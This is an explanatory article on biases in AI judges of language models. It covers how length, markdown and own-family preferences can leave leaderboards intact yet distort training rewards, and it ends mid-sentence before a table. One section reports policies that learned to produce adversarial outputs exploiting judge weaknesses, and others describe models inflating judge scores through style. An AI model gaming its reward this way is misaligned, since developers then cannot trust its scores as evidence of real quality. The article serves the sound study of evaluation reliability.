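# Judge biases that leave model rankings intact but steer training

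## One judge, two uses: ranking models and training them

An AI judge is a model that grades language models' answers. Developers use one when no program can check an answer against a key, as with a travel blog post or an explanation of how interest rates affect daily life. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which works poorly when a question has many good answers. Human graders do better but are slow and expensive. Since 2023, language models have taken over much of this grading, a practice researchers call LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model).

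A judge's scores can be used to rank finished models or as the reward for training a new one. Accurate rankings are only weak evidence that the scores will work well as a reward, because a fault in them may leave the ranking unchanged but still push a model in training towards the wrong kind of answer.

### What a judge returns

A generative judge is a language model that receives the question and the answer in a prompt and writes a verdict, often with reasons. A discriminative judge, usually called a reward model, is a language model fine-tuned to turn a question and an answer directly into a number. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested eleven generative and seven discriminative judges and found systematic biases in both kinds.

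*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts a judge's verdicts into scores, rankings and selections. A judge may give a single answer a score, say 7 out of 10, or simply accept or reject it. It may also pick the better of two answers to the same question, usually with the option of a tie. In each case the judge's prompt can include a reference solution, which matters a great deal for some questions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 graded answers to ten maths questions. It passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

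For longer answers, developers often write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and the judge grades each criterion yes or no. The score is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a medical question has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. An answer that meets the first and third scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

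### From verdicts to a leaderboard

A leaderboard ranks models by an average of the judge's verdicts on their answers, ideally to the same prompts. The average is the mean for scores and the share of accepted answers for yes/no grades. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. The judge scores both turns out of 10, and a model's result is the mean of its 160 scores. In 2023, GPT-4 got 8.99, GPT-3.5 got 7.94 and the open model Vicuna-13B got 6.39.

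When a judge chooses between two models' answers, each model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Six models make 15 possible pairings and thirty make 435, so some pairs meet more often than others, and a raw win rate then depends partly on the opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving models A and B strengths a and b and setting the chance that A beats B to 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal strengths give A a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives it 73%. Katoch, Selby and colleagues recommend a version with extra terms for the judge's known biases in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026).

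Scoring answers one at a time avoids the pairing problem, but the level of the scores then depends on the judge. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports the accuracy of several models on 1,000 short factual questions under two different judges. The untrained model got 3.4% with GPT-4o as the judge and 3.0% with the open model gpt-oss-120b. A version trained with FactGRPO got 5.2% and 5.3%. It leads under both judges, but the order of the models below it changes. A version trained with another method, KnowRL, got two fewer questions right than the untrained model under one judge and one more under the other. The paper advises comparing only scores from the same judge, which is sensible for any leaderboard of this kind.

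### How judges came to be accepted for ranking

Much of the early case for judges rests on the MT-Bench study. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes from 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, and measured how often GPT-4 and a human picked the same winner. GPT-4 agreed with humans in 85% of cases, while two humans agreed with each other in 81%. These figures exclude ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. When ties are included and the changed verdicts are counted as ties, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, against 33% for random verdicts. By either measure, GPT-4 looks about as good as a second human grader.

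However, agreement in the study depended on how far apart the models were, rising from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. Separating GPT-4 from a small open model is easy for a judge, but leaderboards today mostly have to separate models that are close together.

In the second result, Zheng and colleagues compared two versions of Vicuna-7B, one trained on about 3,000 selected conversations and the other on a set roughly 77 times as large. The judge gave them nearly the same MT-Bench score, 5.95 and 6.00, but they scored 37.3% and 47.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 scores highly, without adding much knowledge. MT-Bench is not designed to measure what MMLU measures, so the ranking was not necessarily wrong, but already in 2023 a model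 could raise its judge score a lot by learning how to write an answer.

### The same verdicts as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a training program assigns a number, the reward, to each of a model's answers and adjusts the model so that answers with a high reward become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers, which training shifts. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from checking the answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes, developers have turned to rubrics. An LLM judge grades each criterion in the rubric, and the grades add up to one reward. This lets developers train on a much wider range of tasks, but it makes them depend heavily on the judge.

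Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models on medical and scientific questions with a common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the model samples eight answers, the judge scores them, and the training program compares each score with the group's mean. In one of the paper's examples, six answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, so the mean is 0.675. Training makes the six answers above the mean more likely and the other two less likely, especially the one that scored 0. The slightly changed model then samples answers to the next prompt.

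The policy learns only from score differences within the group, so if all eight answers get the same score, it learns nothing from that prompt, whether the score is 0.2 or 0.9. This is one reason the judge's scoring format matters more in training than on a leaderboard. When Zhang and colleagues replaced yes/no grades with ratings from 0 to 10, fewer answers tied, and the trained model did better in 10 of 16 comparisons.

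Simple grades can still work as a reward. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer the judge accepts earns 1, a rejected answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns 0.5. A model therefore maximizes its expected reward by answering only when the judge is more likely than not to accept its answer. If the judge makes mistakes, an answer's chance of being accepted can differ from its chance of being correct.

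A judge can also improve answers without training. In best-of-n selection, the model samples n answers to a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest judge score.

A judge's verdicts take the same form in evaluation and training, so a team that has built a judge for evaluation can easily use it for training. For example, *Autorubric* (2026) presents a framework for rubric-based evaluation and uses the framework's scores for each criterion in reinforcement learning on about 320 prompts. The judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The mean score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. The paper describes its check with a second judge as inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the rise another judge would confirm.

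### The usual biases of judges

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. True quality is the score the answer would get from the standard the judge stands in for, such as a panel of careful human experts. Noise is random and averages out over many prompts, but bias is systematic and does not. Katoch and colleagues point out that more comparisons therefore only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

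Length bias is the best-known case. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer higher in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. Newer judges differ even in whether they favour longer or shorter answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie, then calculated how often each judge picked the longer answer minus how often it picked the shorter one, as shares of all pairs. The results ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly favoured shorter answers.

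Formatting had a larger effect in the same experiments. The judges compared a plain-prose answer with the same content formatted in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to +1, four of the five judges favoured the markdown version by 0.40 to 0.76, and GPT-4o favoured it by 0.10. This preference may not be a bias if markdown makes answers easier to read, so Soumik compared the judges with two human annotators. The sample was only 30 pairs, but the gap was wide: the humans chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

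Judges can also favor a confident tone. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one answer states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the other that "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." A judge with this bias picks the second. To measure the bias, they took pairs for which humans had already chosen the better answer, rewrote the worse answer to sound more assertive and the better one to sound less so, and calculated the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. The share was 6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% for Prometheus-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging.

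Position bias arises when a judge compares two answers and favours one because of its position, for instance whichever comes first. In 2023 GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of pairs of similar answers. Soumik found almost no position bias in his five judges and suggests that better instruction tuning has removed it, but it seems too early to conclude that. He tested the judges on pairs of identical answers, and Zheng and colleagues had already found that judges reliably call such pairs a tie, even judges with a strong position bias on answers that differ. When Zhou and colleagues used answers of different quality, moving the worse answer to first place overturned 8% to 53% of the correct verdicts, depending on the judge.

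Own-family preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model or from others by the same developer, as when GPT-4 gives GPT-3.5 more wins than human graders do. The evidence for it is the least settled of the five biases. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and they considered their data too limited to draw a conclusion. In a later analysis of MT-Bench data, Katoch and colleagues estimated GPT-4's preference for its own family at 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale, enough to turn an even match into 60 to 40. They give no confidence interval for this figure, and their correction moves provider-affiliated models up, although removing a bias in their favour would be expected to move them down.

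### Two decisions about one judge

A judge that usually picks the better answer can still have these biases. Two of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested were right on 83% of ordinary pairs, but when the pairs contained misleading features, one lost 11% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23%. Better agreement with a reference also doesn't always make a better reward. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, switching one judge from yes/no grades to ratings made its verdicts less accurate in every setting, yet the models trained on the ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Some of those gains were no larger than the spread between repeated runs, and another LLM judge measured them, so they don't prove that the ratings were better. They do show that measuring a judge's accuracy on fixed answers is not a substitute for testing it in training.

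On a leaderboard, whatever the judge adds equally to all models (the shared bias) leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Only what it adds to one model more than another (the differential bias) can alter the order. In training, however, a policy can change its answers to include more of whatever the judge overrates. When Yue and Vance trained models with a grader that rewarded long answers, the models also gave long answers to new questions in all 8 runs. Such training can then distort leaderboards too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies that learned from their judges to write adversarial outputs, which exploit weaknesses in the grading. These outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with an LLM judge.

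Two questions about a judge that ranks models well therefore need separate answers: whether true quality would put these particular models in the same order, and whether the judge can also serve as a reward for a policy that will change its answers in response to the scores.

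## Splitting the judge's bias into three quantities

In symbols, the judge's score s for one answer is the sum of the answer's true quality q, the judge's bias b on that answer and noise e:

s = q + b + e

The bias may be positive or negative, and it may differ from one answer to the next.

A leaderboard uses average scores. For a model m, let S_m be the average score of its answers, Q_m their average true quality and B_m their average bias. If the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging over 400 prompts cuts it to 0.05. With enough prompts, S_m is very nearly Q_m + B_m.

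### A running example

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 10 and adds 1.2 points to any answer with headed sections. The standard that the judge is meant to approximate gives no credit for headings, so the whole 1.2 points is bias, and the judge has no other bias. Three models, A, B and C, answer the same prompts, and each uses headed sections in some of its answers. A model's feature share is the fraction of its answers that have headed sections.

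| Model | True quality | Feature share | Average bias | Judged average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 30% | 0.360 | 6.360 |
| B | 6.5 | 32% | 0.384 | 6.884 |
| C | 7.2 | 28% | 0.336 | 7.536 |

Model A gets the 1.2 points on 30% of its answers, which raises its average score by 0.36. All three models score too high, but their order is right and the gaps are close to the true ones. B leads A by 0.524 instead of 0.5, and C leads B by 0.652 instead of 0.7.

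### The shared and the differential part

The shared bias is the mean of the models' average biases, here (0.360 + 0.384 + 0.336)/3 = 0.36. Each model's differential bias is its average bias minus the shared bias, which gives 0 for A, +0.024 for B and −0.024 for C. The largest difference between two models is 0.048, the advantage of B over C.

To compare two models, a leaderboard in effect subtracts one average from the other:

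S_C − S_B = (Q_C − Q_B) + (B_C − B_B) = 0.7 − 0.048 = 0.652

The shared 0.36 is in both averages, so it cancels out. A shared 3.6 would also cancel out, as long as no score was capped at the top of the scale.

Shared bias does matter when someone compares a score with a fixed threshold. If a team releases only models that average at least 7.5, C passes with 7.536, although its true quality is 7.2. Researchers in educational measurement have long made this distinction, using the terms relative and absolute error. According to *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs*, relative error matters for comparing two schools' standing, and absolute error for comparing one school's score with a threshold.

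### Where the term "common-mode" comes from

Shared bias is also called common-mode bias, a term from electronics. In the 1939 patent *Amplifier*, Jan Friedrich Toennies described a circuit for recording voltages from living tissue. All points on a body are electrically connected, so activity elsewhere can move the voltage at two electrodes up or down together. Toennies called this "common modulation". He wanted to measure only the voltage difference between the electrodes, so he designed the circuit to leave its output unchanged when both inputs moved by the same amount in the same direction.

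Suppose the interference adds 50 units at both electrodes, whose own signals are 3 and 1. The readings are 53 and 51, and their difference is 2, the same as without the interference. Real circuits cancel the interference less perfectly. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Difference Amplifier*, the common part disappears completely only if the resistances in the circuit match. If the amplifier boosts the first reading by 1% more than the second, the difference becomes 53.53 − 51 = 2.53, about a quarter too high. A small mismatch can cause a large error when the common part is large. On a leaderboard, the mismatch is the difference in feature shares, which is small in the running example.

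Statistical models of judging make the same split. Katoch and colleagues give each judge a severity, which moves its scores for all models alike, and an affinity for particular models. Their formula for comparing two answers includes the difference in affinity but not the severity. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) splits 350,000 verdicts from nine judges into the effects of the model, the prompt, the judge and their combinations. Again, a judge's general leniency does not add to the error in comparing two models, but its tendency to favour particular models does. Using more prompts does not reduce this tendency, so it limits how reliable a single judge's ranking can be.

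Anand expresses this limit as the share of the variation in judged averages that reflects differences between the models. With one judge from a pool of six current models, the share could not exceed 0.80 on MT-Bench, however many questions he used. Adding three judges to the pool, including a deliberately weak one and an older one, lowered the limit to 0.60. In both cases the judges scored answers one at a time. When they instead chose between two answers, shown in both orders, the limit was 0.99, so differential bias depends on the format of the verdict as well as on the judge.

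### "Shared" depends on which models are compared

If we add a model D to the running example, with a true quality of 6.8 and headed sections in 90% of its answers, its average bias is 1.08 and its judged average is 7.88. This puts it first, ahead of C, although C is better by 0.4 points. The judge still adds 1.2 points for headed sections, but the shared bias is now 0.54, and the largest difference in bias between two models has risen from 0.048 to 0.744. Whether a judge's bias is shared therefore depends on which models are being compared. Soumik warns that a preference for markdown could disadvantage models trained on text with little of it. Such models would have low feature shares, and a leaderboard that included them would have a large differential bias.

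Real scores show the same dependence. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and score all the answers from 1 to 10. The answers' true quality is unknown, but it is the same for every judge, so subtracting one judge's average score from another's removes it and leaves the difference between their biases, plus a little noise.

| Model | Score from GPT-5.2 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
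|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.20 | 9.88 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.90 | 8.58 | 1.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.09 | 7.16 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 1.04 |

The choice between the two judges would hardly affect a leaderboard of the first three models, because Gemini scores all three about 1.7 points higher and the gaps between them stay almost the same. When GPT-5.2 is included, the top place depends on the judge, since each judge ranks itself first. That looks like own-family preference, though we can't tell from the table which judge is closer to the truth.

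It also can't show anything that both judges overrate equally. Zhu and colleagues measure each judge's offset from the average of the five judges, and they point out that this average includes any bias common to all five. If every judge on a panel added 1.2 points for headed sections, their offsets would all be zero and the panel's average would contain the full bonus. Averaging over judges doesn't remove a bias that several judges have in common. Such a bias is different from shared bias as defined here, which is common to several models under one judge and can't be found by comparing those models.

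### The within-prompt slope

The average bias of a model depends on both how much the judge rewards a feature and how often the model's answers have it. The within-prompt slope measures only the first. It is the change in the judge's score when you add the feature to an answer without changing the content. In the running example, the slope is 1.2. If headed sections did help readers, say by 0.3 points of true quality, then 0.3 points of the slope would be merit and 0.9 would be bias.

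With β for the slope and p_m for the feature share of model m, the average bias in the example is B_m = β × p_m, and the difference between two models m and k is

B_m − B_k = β × (p_m − p_k)

A small difference in bias can come from a small slope or from similar feature shares, and the difference alone is not enough to determine which. The difference of 0.048 between B and C is a slope of 1.2 times a gap of 4 percentage points, but a slope of 0.12 and a gap of 40 percentage points would give the same difference. If all three models used headed sections in exactly 30% of their answers, the differential bias would be zero whatever the slope. The shared bias does not determine the slope either, because 0.36 could be 1.2 points on 30% of the answers or 0.4 points on 90% of them.

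Collecting more verdicts of the same kind does not help measure the judge's bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* for judges that compare individual answers. They use a Bradley–Terry model in which every answer has its own quality and the judge adds a bonus c for elaborate wording. If the quality of every elaborate answer rises by some amount and c falls by the same amount, each answer's total of quality plus bonus stays the same, so the model predicts the same verdicts. The comparisons therefore determine only this total, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality. In tests with real judges, they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold and still learned nothing about c.

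The averages in the running example have the same ambiguity, because a judge with no bias would produce 6.36, 6.884 and 7.536 if those were the models' true qualities. Finding the slope requires answers to the same prompt that differ only in the feature. Xu and colleagues made such pairs for GPT-4o-mini to judge, and it preferred the markdown version every time. It also preferred answers with added elaboration every time, but marked answers down for obvious filler. Both additions make an answer longer, so a single slope for length would not have shown the difference.

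### Constant for every answer, or equal only on average

A judge can leave a ranking intact by adding a constant to every score, which is how people often describe this kind of bias, but the judge in the running example doesn't add the same amount to every answer. A second judge that adds 0.36 points to every answer, with or without headings, gives the three models 6.36, 6.86 and 7.56. The two judges are practically indistinguishable on a leaderboard, because no model's average differs between them by more than 0.024, which is less than the noise left after 400 prompts in the earlier illustration.

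The two judges can rank answers to the same prompt differently. Suppose a plain answer has a true quality of 7.0 and an answer with headed sections has 6.5. The judge with the constant bias scores them 7.36 and 6.86, which keeps them in the right order. The judge that overrates headings scores them 7.0 and 7.7, so the worse answer wins. The first judge has a slope of 0 and the second a slope of 1.2, yet both have a shared bias of 0.36. The comparison with electronics can mislead here, because the interference in Toennies's circuit reaches both electrodes at once and cancels at every moment, while the heading bonus cancels only after averaging over many prompts.

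If models A and B use headed sections independently of each other, B alone has them on 0.32 × 0.70 = 22.4% of the prompts, and A alone on 0.30 × 0.68 = 20.4%. One of the two models therefore gets an undeserved advantage of 1.2 points on almost 43% of the prompts. These errors go in both directions and mostly cancel in the averages, leaving 2% of 1.2, or 0.024 points, so the leaderboard is nearly right about A and B despite large errors on many prompts.

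A judge's bias may also vary from prompt to prompt but be the same for all answers to one prompt. For example, a judge may score every answer to a medical question a full point too high. This bias cancels when we compare models on the same prompts or compare two answers to one prompt, so it adds nothing to the slope.

Differences between prompts can also make a judge look better than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference scores. The correlation across all answers was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's mean from both sets of scores, which leaves only the differences between answers to the same prompt, lowered it to 0.27. About three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts, and that variation doesn't help in choosing among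 answers to the same prompt. Selecting the answer the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

Landesberg did not measure a slope, and much of the weakness he found came from ties, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. On a separate set of answer pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly raised the improvement from 21% to 61% of the maximum possible. A low correlation within prompts is therefore not evidence of a large slope. A judge can also follow quality closely and still add a fixed bonus for headings, so a high correlation does not rule out a large slope.

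## Deciding whether the ranking stands

A leaderboard puts two models in the right order when the better one's true lead is larger than the judge's bias in favour of the weaker one. For a better model m and a weaker model k, the condition is

Q_m − Q_k > B_k − B_m

If the judge favours the better model, the right-hand side is negative and the condition always holds. The whole ranking is right when every pair meets the condition, apart from noise, which more prompts reduce. In the running example with model D included, five of the six pairs meet it.

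| Pair (better model first) | True lead | Bias in favour of the weaker model | Judged order |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | 1.2 | 0.024 | right |
| D and A | 0.8 | −0.720 | right |
| C and B | 0.7 | 0.048 | right |
| B and A | 0.5 | −0.024 | right |
| C and D | 0.4 | 0.744 | wrong |
| D and B | 0.3 | −0.696 | right |

The heading bonus raises D's score far more than any other, but it causes only one error. It only widens the lead D already has over A and B.

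People who use a judge see only the judged lead, which is the true lead plus the difference in bias. If the judged lead is larger than any difference in bias the judge could plausibly produce, the order is right. The heading bonus can shift a comparison by at most 1.2 points, when one model always uses headed sections and the other never does. Only D's judged lead over A, 1.52 points, is larger than that. For the other pairs, you have to count the headed sections. D's feature share is 62 percentage points higher than C's, which adds 0.744 points to D's judged lead over C. That lead is only 0.344 points, so without the bonus C would be ahead by 0.4. This calculation works only if someone has measured the slope and the judge has no other bias.

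*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a simpler and stricter rule. Given enough data, the ranking is right if every model's bias is smaller than half the smallest true gap. Models A, B and C fail this test because each has a bias of about 0.36 and half the smallest gap is 0.25. Their order is still right because they share most of that bias.

### Average scores near the top of the scale

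A constant bonus preserves the gaps between average scores only if it doesn't push any score past the top of the scale. Suppose one model's answers are all worth 7.0, while half of another model's answers are worth 5.0 and half 9.4, for an average of 7.2. A judge adds 2 points to every answer, on a scale that ends at 10. The first model now averages 9.0. The second gets 7.0 on half its answers and 10 on the rest, because 11.4 is capped at 10, so it averages 8.5 and falls behind the first.

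The MT-Bench scores that Zhu and colleagues collected probably contain a ceiling effect. GPT-5.2 gave its own answers an average of 8.67. Gemini 3 Flash scored three of the other models 1.7 points higher than GPT-5.2 did, but it could not have done the same for GPT-5.2's answers, because their average would have been 10.37, above the top of the scale. Some of the apparent own-family preference in these scores would therefore have appeared even if the judges had no such preference.

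### Pairwise verdicts

When a judge picks the better of two answers, the leaderboard usually comes from a Bradley–Terry fit. The fit estimates a strength for each model, choosing the values that make the observed wins and losses most likely. The predictions depend only on differences in strength, so the overall level is arbitrary and can be fixed by, for instance, setting the average strength to zero.

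If the judge favours each model by some amount on this scale, the fit returns each model's true strength plus the judge's bias. Any bias shared by all the models disappears when the program sets the scale's zero point, but differences in bias between models remain. Suppose X has a true lead of 0.5 over Y, so X should win 62% of comparisons. A judge that favours Y over X by 0.7 turns this lead into a deficit of 0.2, and X wins only 45%. Length-controlled win rates are meant to remove one such bias by including a term for answer length in the fit.

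The heading bonus works differently because it varies from prompt to prompt. If B's answer is 0.5 points better than A's on every prompt, an unbiased judge without noise would always pick B. With the bonus, A wins on the 20.4% of prompts where only A uses headed sections, so B's win rate drops to 79.6%, which still puts it ahead of A. Model D, however, beats C on the 64.8% of prompts where only D uses headed sections, and takes first place, as it does with average scores.

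### Yes/no grades and Youden's J

A judge that gives yes/no grades can make two kinds of error, rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, starts from the formula for the share of a model's answers that the judge accepts. For a model with accuracy a, it is

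a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 scores two models with accuracies of 0.50 and 0.60. The weaker model gets 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.625, and the stronger gets 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.69. Both scores are too high, and the gap has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.065. The ratio of the two gaps, 0.65, is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A judge with the same error rates for all models multiplies every gap by J, so the ranking stays correct as long as J is above zero.

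In this example, the bias is larger for the weaker model (0.125) than for the stronger one (0.09), because the weaker model makes more mistakes for the judge to accept. When the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the difference in bias (here 0.035) is always smaller than the stronger model's true lead (here 0.10).

If the judge's specificity is only 0.50 for the weaker model, perhaps because that model phrases its mistakes more convincingly, the weaker model's accepted share rises to 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725, above the stronger model's 0.69. The ranking flips when specificity for the weaker model falls below 0.57.

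Quite crude judges can meet the condition. *Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared thirteen judges with human graders on nine models' short answers to 400 trivia questions. One judge was a program that accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer word for word. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, this program scored 64 out of 100, while individual human graders averaged 96 against their majority vote. Yet its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking. The paper compares such a judge to a very strict teacher who marks everyone down alike.

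A judge that treats every model the same way can still rank them wrongly when there are more than two grades. Suppose a judge on a three-point scale gives a 3 to every answer that deserves a 2 and makes no other mistakes. A model whose answers all deserve a 2 gets an average of 3.0 instead of 2.0. It then beats a better model with 40% of its answers deserving a 1 and 60% a 3, whose average is correctly scored as 2.2. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that with three or more grades, the judge's scores cannot always determine the true order, even with unlimited data and the same error rates for every model. With two grades they can, provided the judge does better than chance. Their tests on five benchmarks suggest that the problem affects some rankings but not all. For example, the rankings on GPQA and SummEval held up under different assumptions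 about the judge, but those on Omni-MATH did not.

### A reversed comparison on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler tested the assumption of equal error rates on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two smaller models with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

In biology, Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 percentage points. Both judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4, put Qwen ahead instead, by 12.7 and 11.5 points respectively. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, so anyone who looked only at the judges' grades would have reported a clear win for the less accurate model.

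The difference in the judges' sensitivity between Qwen and Gemma 3 matters more than their low specificity for Gemma, which Fiedler points to. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's, while its specificity was poor for both, at 0.395 and 0.348. Using Qwen's sensitivity in the formula for Gemma puts Gemma ahead again, whereas using Qwen's specificity leaves the order reversed. The same is true for the other judge.

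Some of these rejections may be consistent with the judges' instructions. The judges had to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but Fiedler counted an answer as right if its final letter was right. Even a careful judge would therefore show low sensitivity on a model that reaches the right letter through incomplete reasoning. The result is still wrong for a leaderboard meant to show accuracy, but the remedy may be to ask the judge a different question.

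Developers can correct yes/no grades by estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity on answers with known grades and then solving the formula for a. To save work, they may estimate the error rates on one model's answers and use them for all models, which Fiedler calls shared calibration. In a comparison of two models, this divides the judged gap by J, so it can enlarge the gap but cannot reverse it if J is positive. When Fiedler applied the error rates from Qwen's answers to both models, Mistral Large's gap widened from −0.127 to −0.330, which made a wrong result look more decisive.

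A judge can also get the gap right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large as the judge put Gemma ahead by 0.025, almost exactly the true 0.026. But its J was below 0.2 for both models, so the gap would have shrunk to about 0.004 if its error rates had been the same for both. They happened to differ in a way that restored the gap. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the gap was −0.040, although the interval included zero.

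### High agreement with experts is not enough

Teams often justify a judge by how often it agrees with experts. Dorner and colleagues show that agreement is weak evidence that a judge ranks close models correctly. If a judge agrees with the true yes/no grades on a share r of answers, it can overstate or understate a given model's score by up to 1 − r. In the worst case, all its errors raise one model's score and lower the other's, so agreement alone guarantees the order only when the true gap is above 2(1 − r). This threshold is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement and still 2 points at 99%, which is about the gap between many leading models.

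A judge's errors rarely reverse a ranking, but they can when the judge is weaker than the models it grades. Suppose a judge gets 84 of 100 yes/no questions right and then grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model X gets the same 84 right plus 6 more, and model Y gets the same 84 plus 10 more. X disagrees with the judge on 6 questions and scores 94, while Y disagrees on 10 and scores 90. The judge marks a model wrong wherever the model gets right a question the judge missed, so it ranks X above Y even though Y is more accurate.

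In a realistic version of the test, Dorner and colleagues also used the answers of Llama-3 70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU questions, to grade the ten best models on a public MMLU leaderboard. The order changed a great deal, though it was not fully reversed. This is a harsher test than most judges face, because a judge that reads an answer's reasoning may recognize a solution it would not have found itself. The result is still a reason for caution when the top models on a leaderboard are better at the task than the judge.

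### How judges' rankings compare with human votes

The largest comparison of this kind is *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), in which each of 48 judges scored the answers of 63 models to 500 difficult prompts. Eight of the judges were reward models, and the other 40 were ten language models, each used with four prompt formats. The researchers compared each judge's ranking of the models with a ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models.

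They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the running example with model D, the judge orders five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with a five-step verbal scale, reached 0.83, so it ordered roughly one pair in twelve differently from the human voters. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82.

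Gera and colleagues also measured how much each judge favoured particular models. They first corrected for some judges' tendency to exaggerate differences, which widens the gaps between models without changing their order. For example, where humans prefer the stronger model in 80% of comparisons, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it in more than 90%. They then calculated how much each model's win rate with the judge differed from its win rate with humans, and how widely these differences varied across models. Judges with more variation ranked the models less accurately (a correlation of −0.56), as one would expect if favouring particular models damages rankings.

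The format of the verdict mattered almost as much as the choice of judge. Numerical and verbal ratings produced better rankings than comparisons with a fixed reference answer, except when GPT-4o was the judge. Anand's results favoured comparisons, but he measured how consistently judges separate models, which they can do even when they share the same error.

The human ranking is an imperfect standard. The voters and the judges saw different prompts, and the votes reflect what users like, which may include headings and length. A judge biased toward the same features would score well on this test.

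### Own-family preference as a differential bias

Own-family preference is the standard example of a differential bias because it raises scores for only one developer's models. It may cancel out when two models from that family are compared, but it fully affects any comparison between one of them and a model from another family.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured the effect with current judges. Five models from three providers judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine models. Each comparison came with a human vote, and the judges saw it in both orders. Han and Kim had preregistered the prediction that the median tau between the judges' rankings and the human ranking would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The table shows each judge's tau and how much more it favoured its own provider's models than human voters did, relative to how it treated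 other providers' models. On this second measure, 0.10 is 10 percentage points of win rate.

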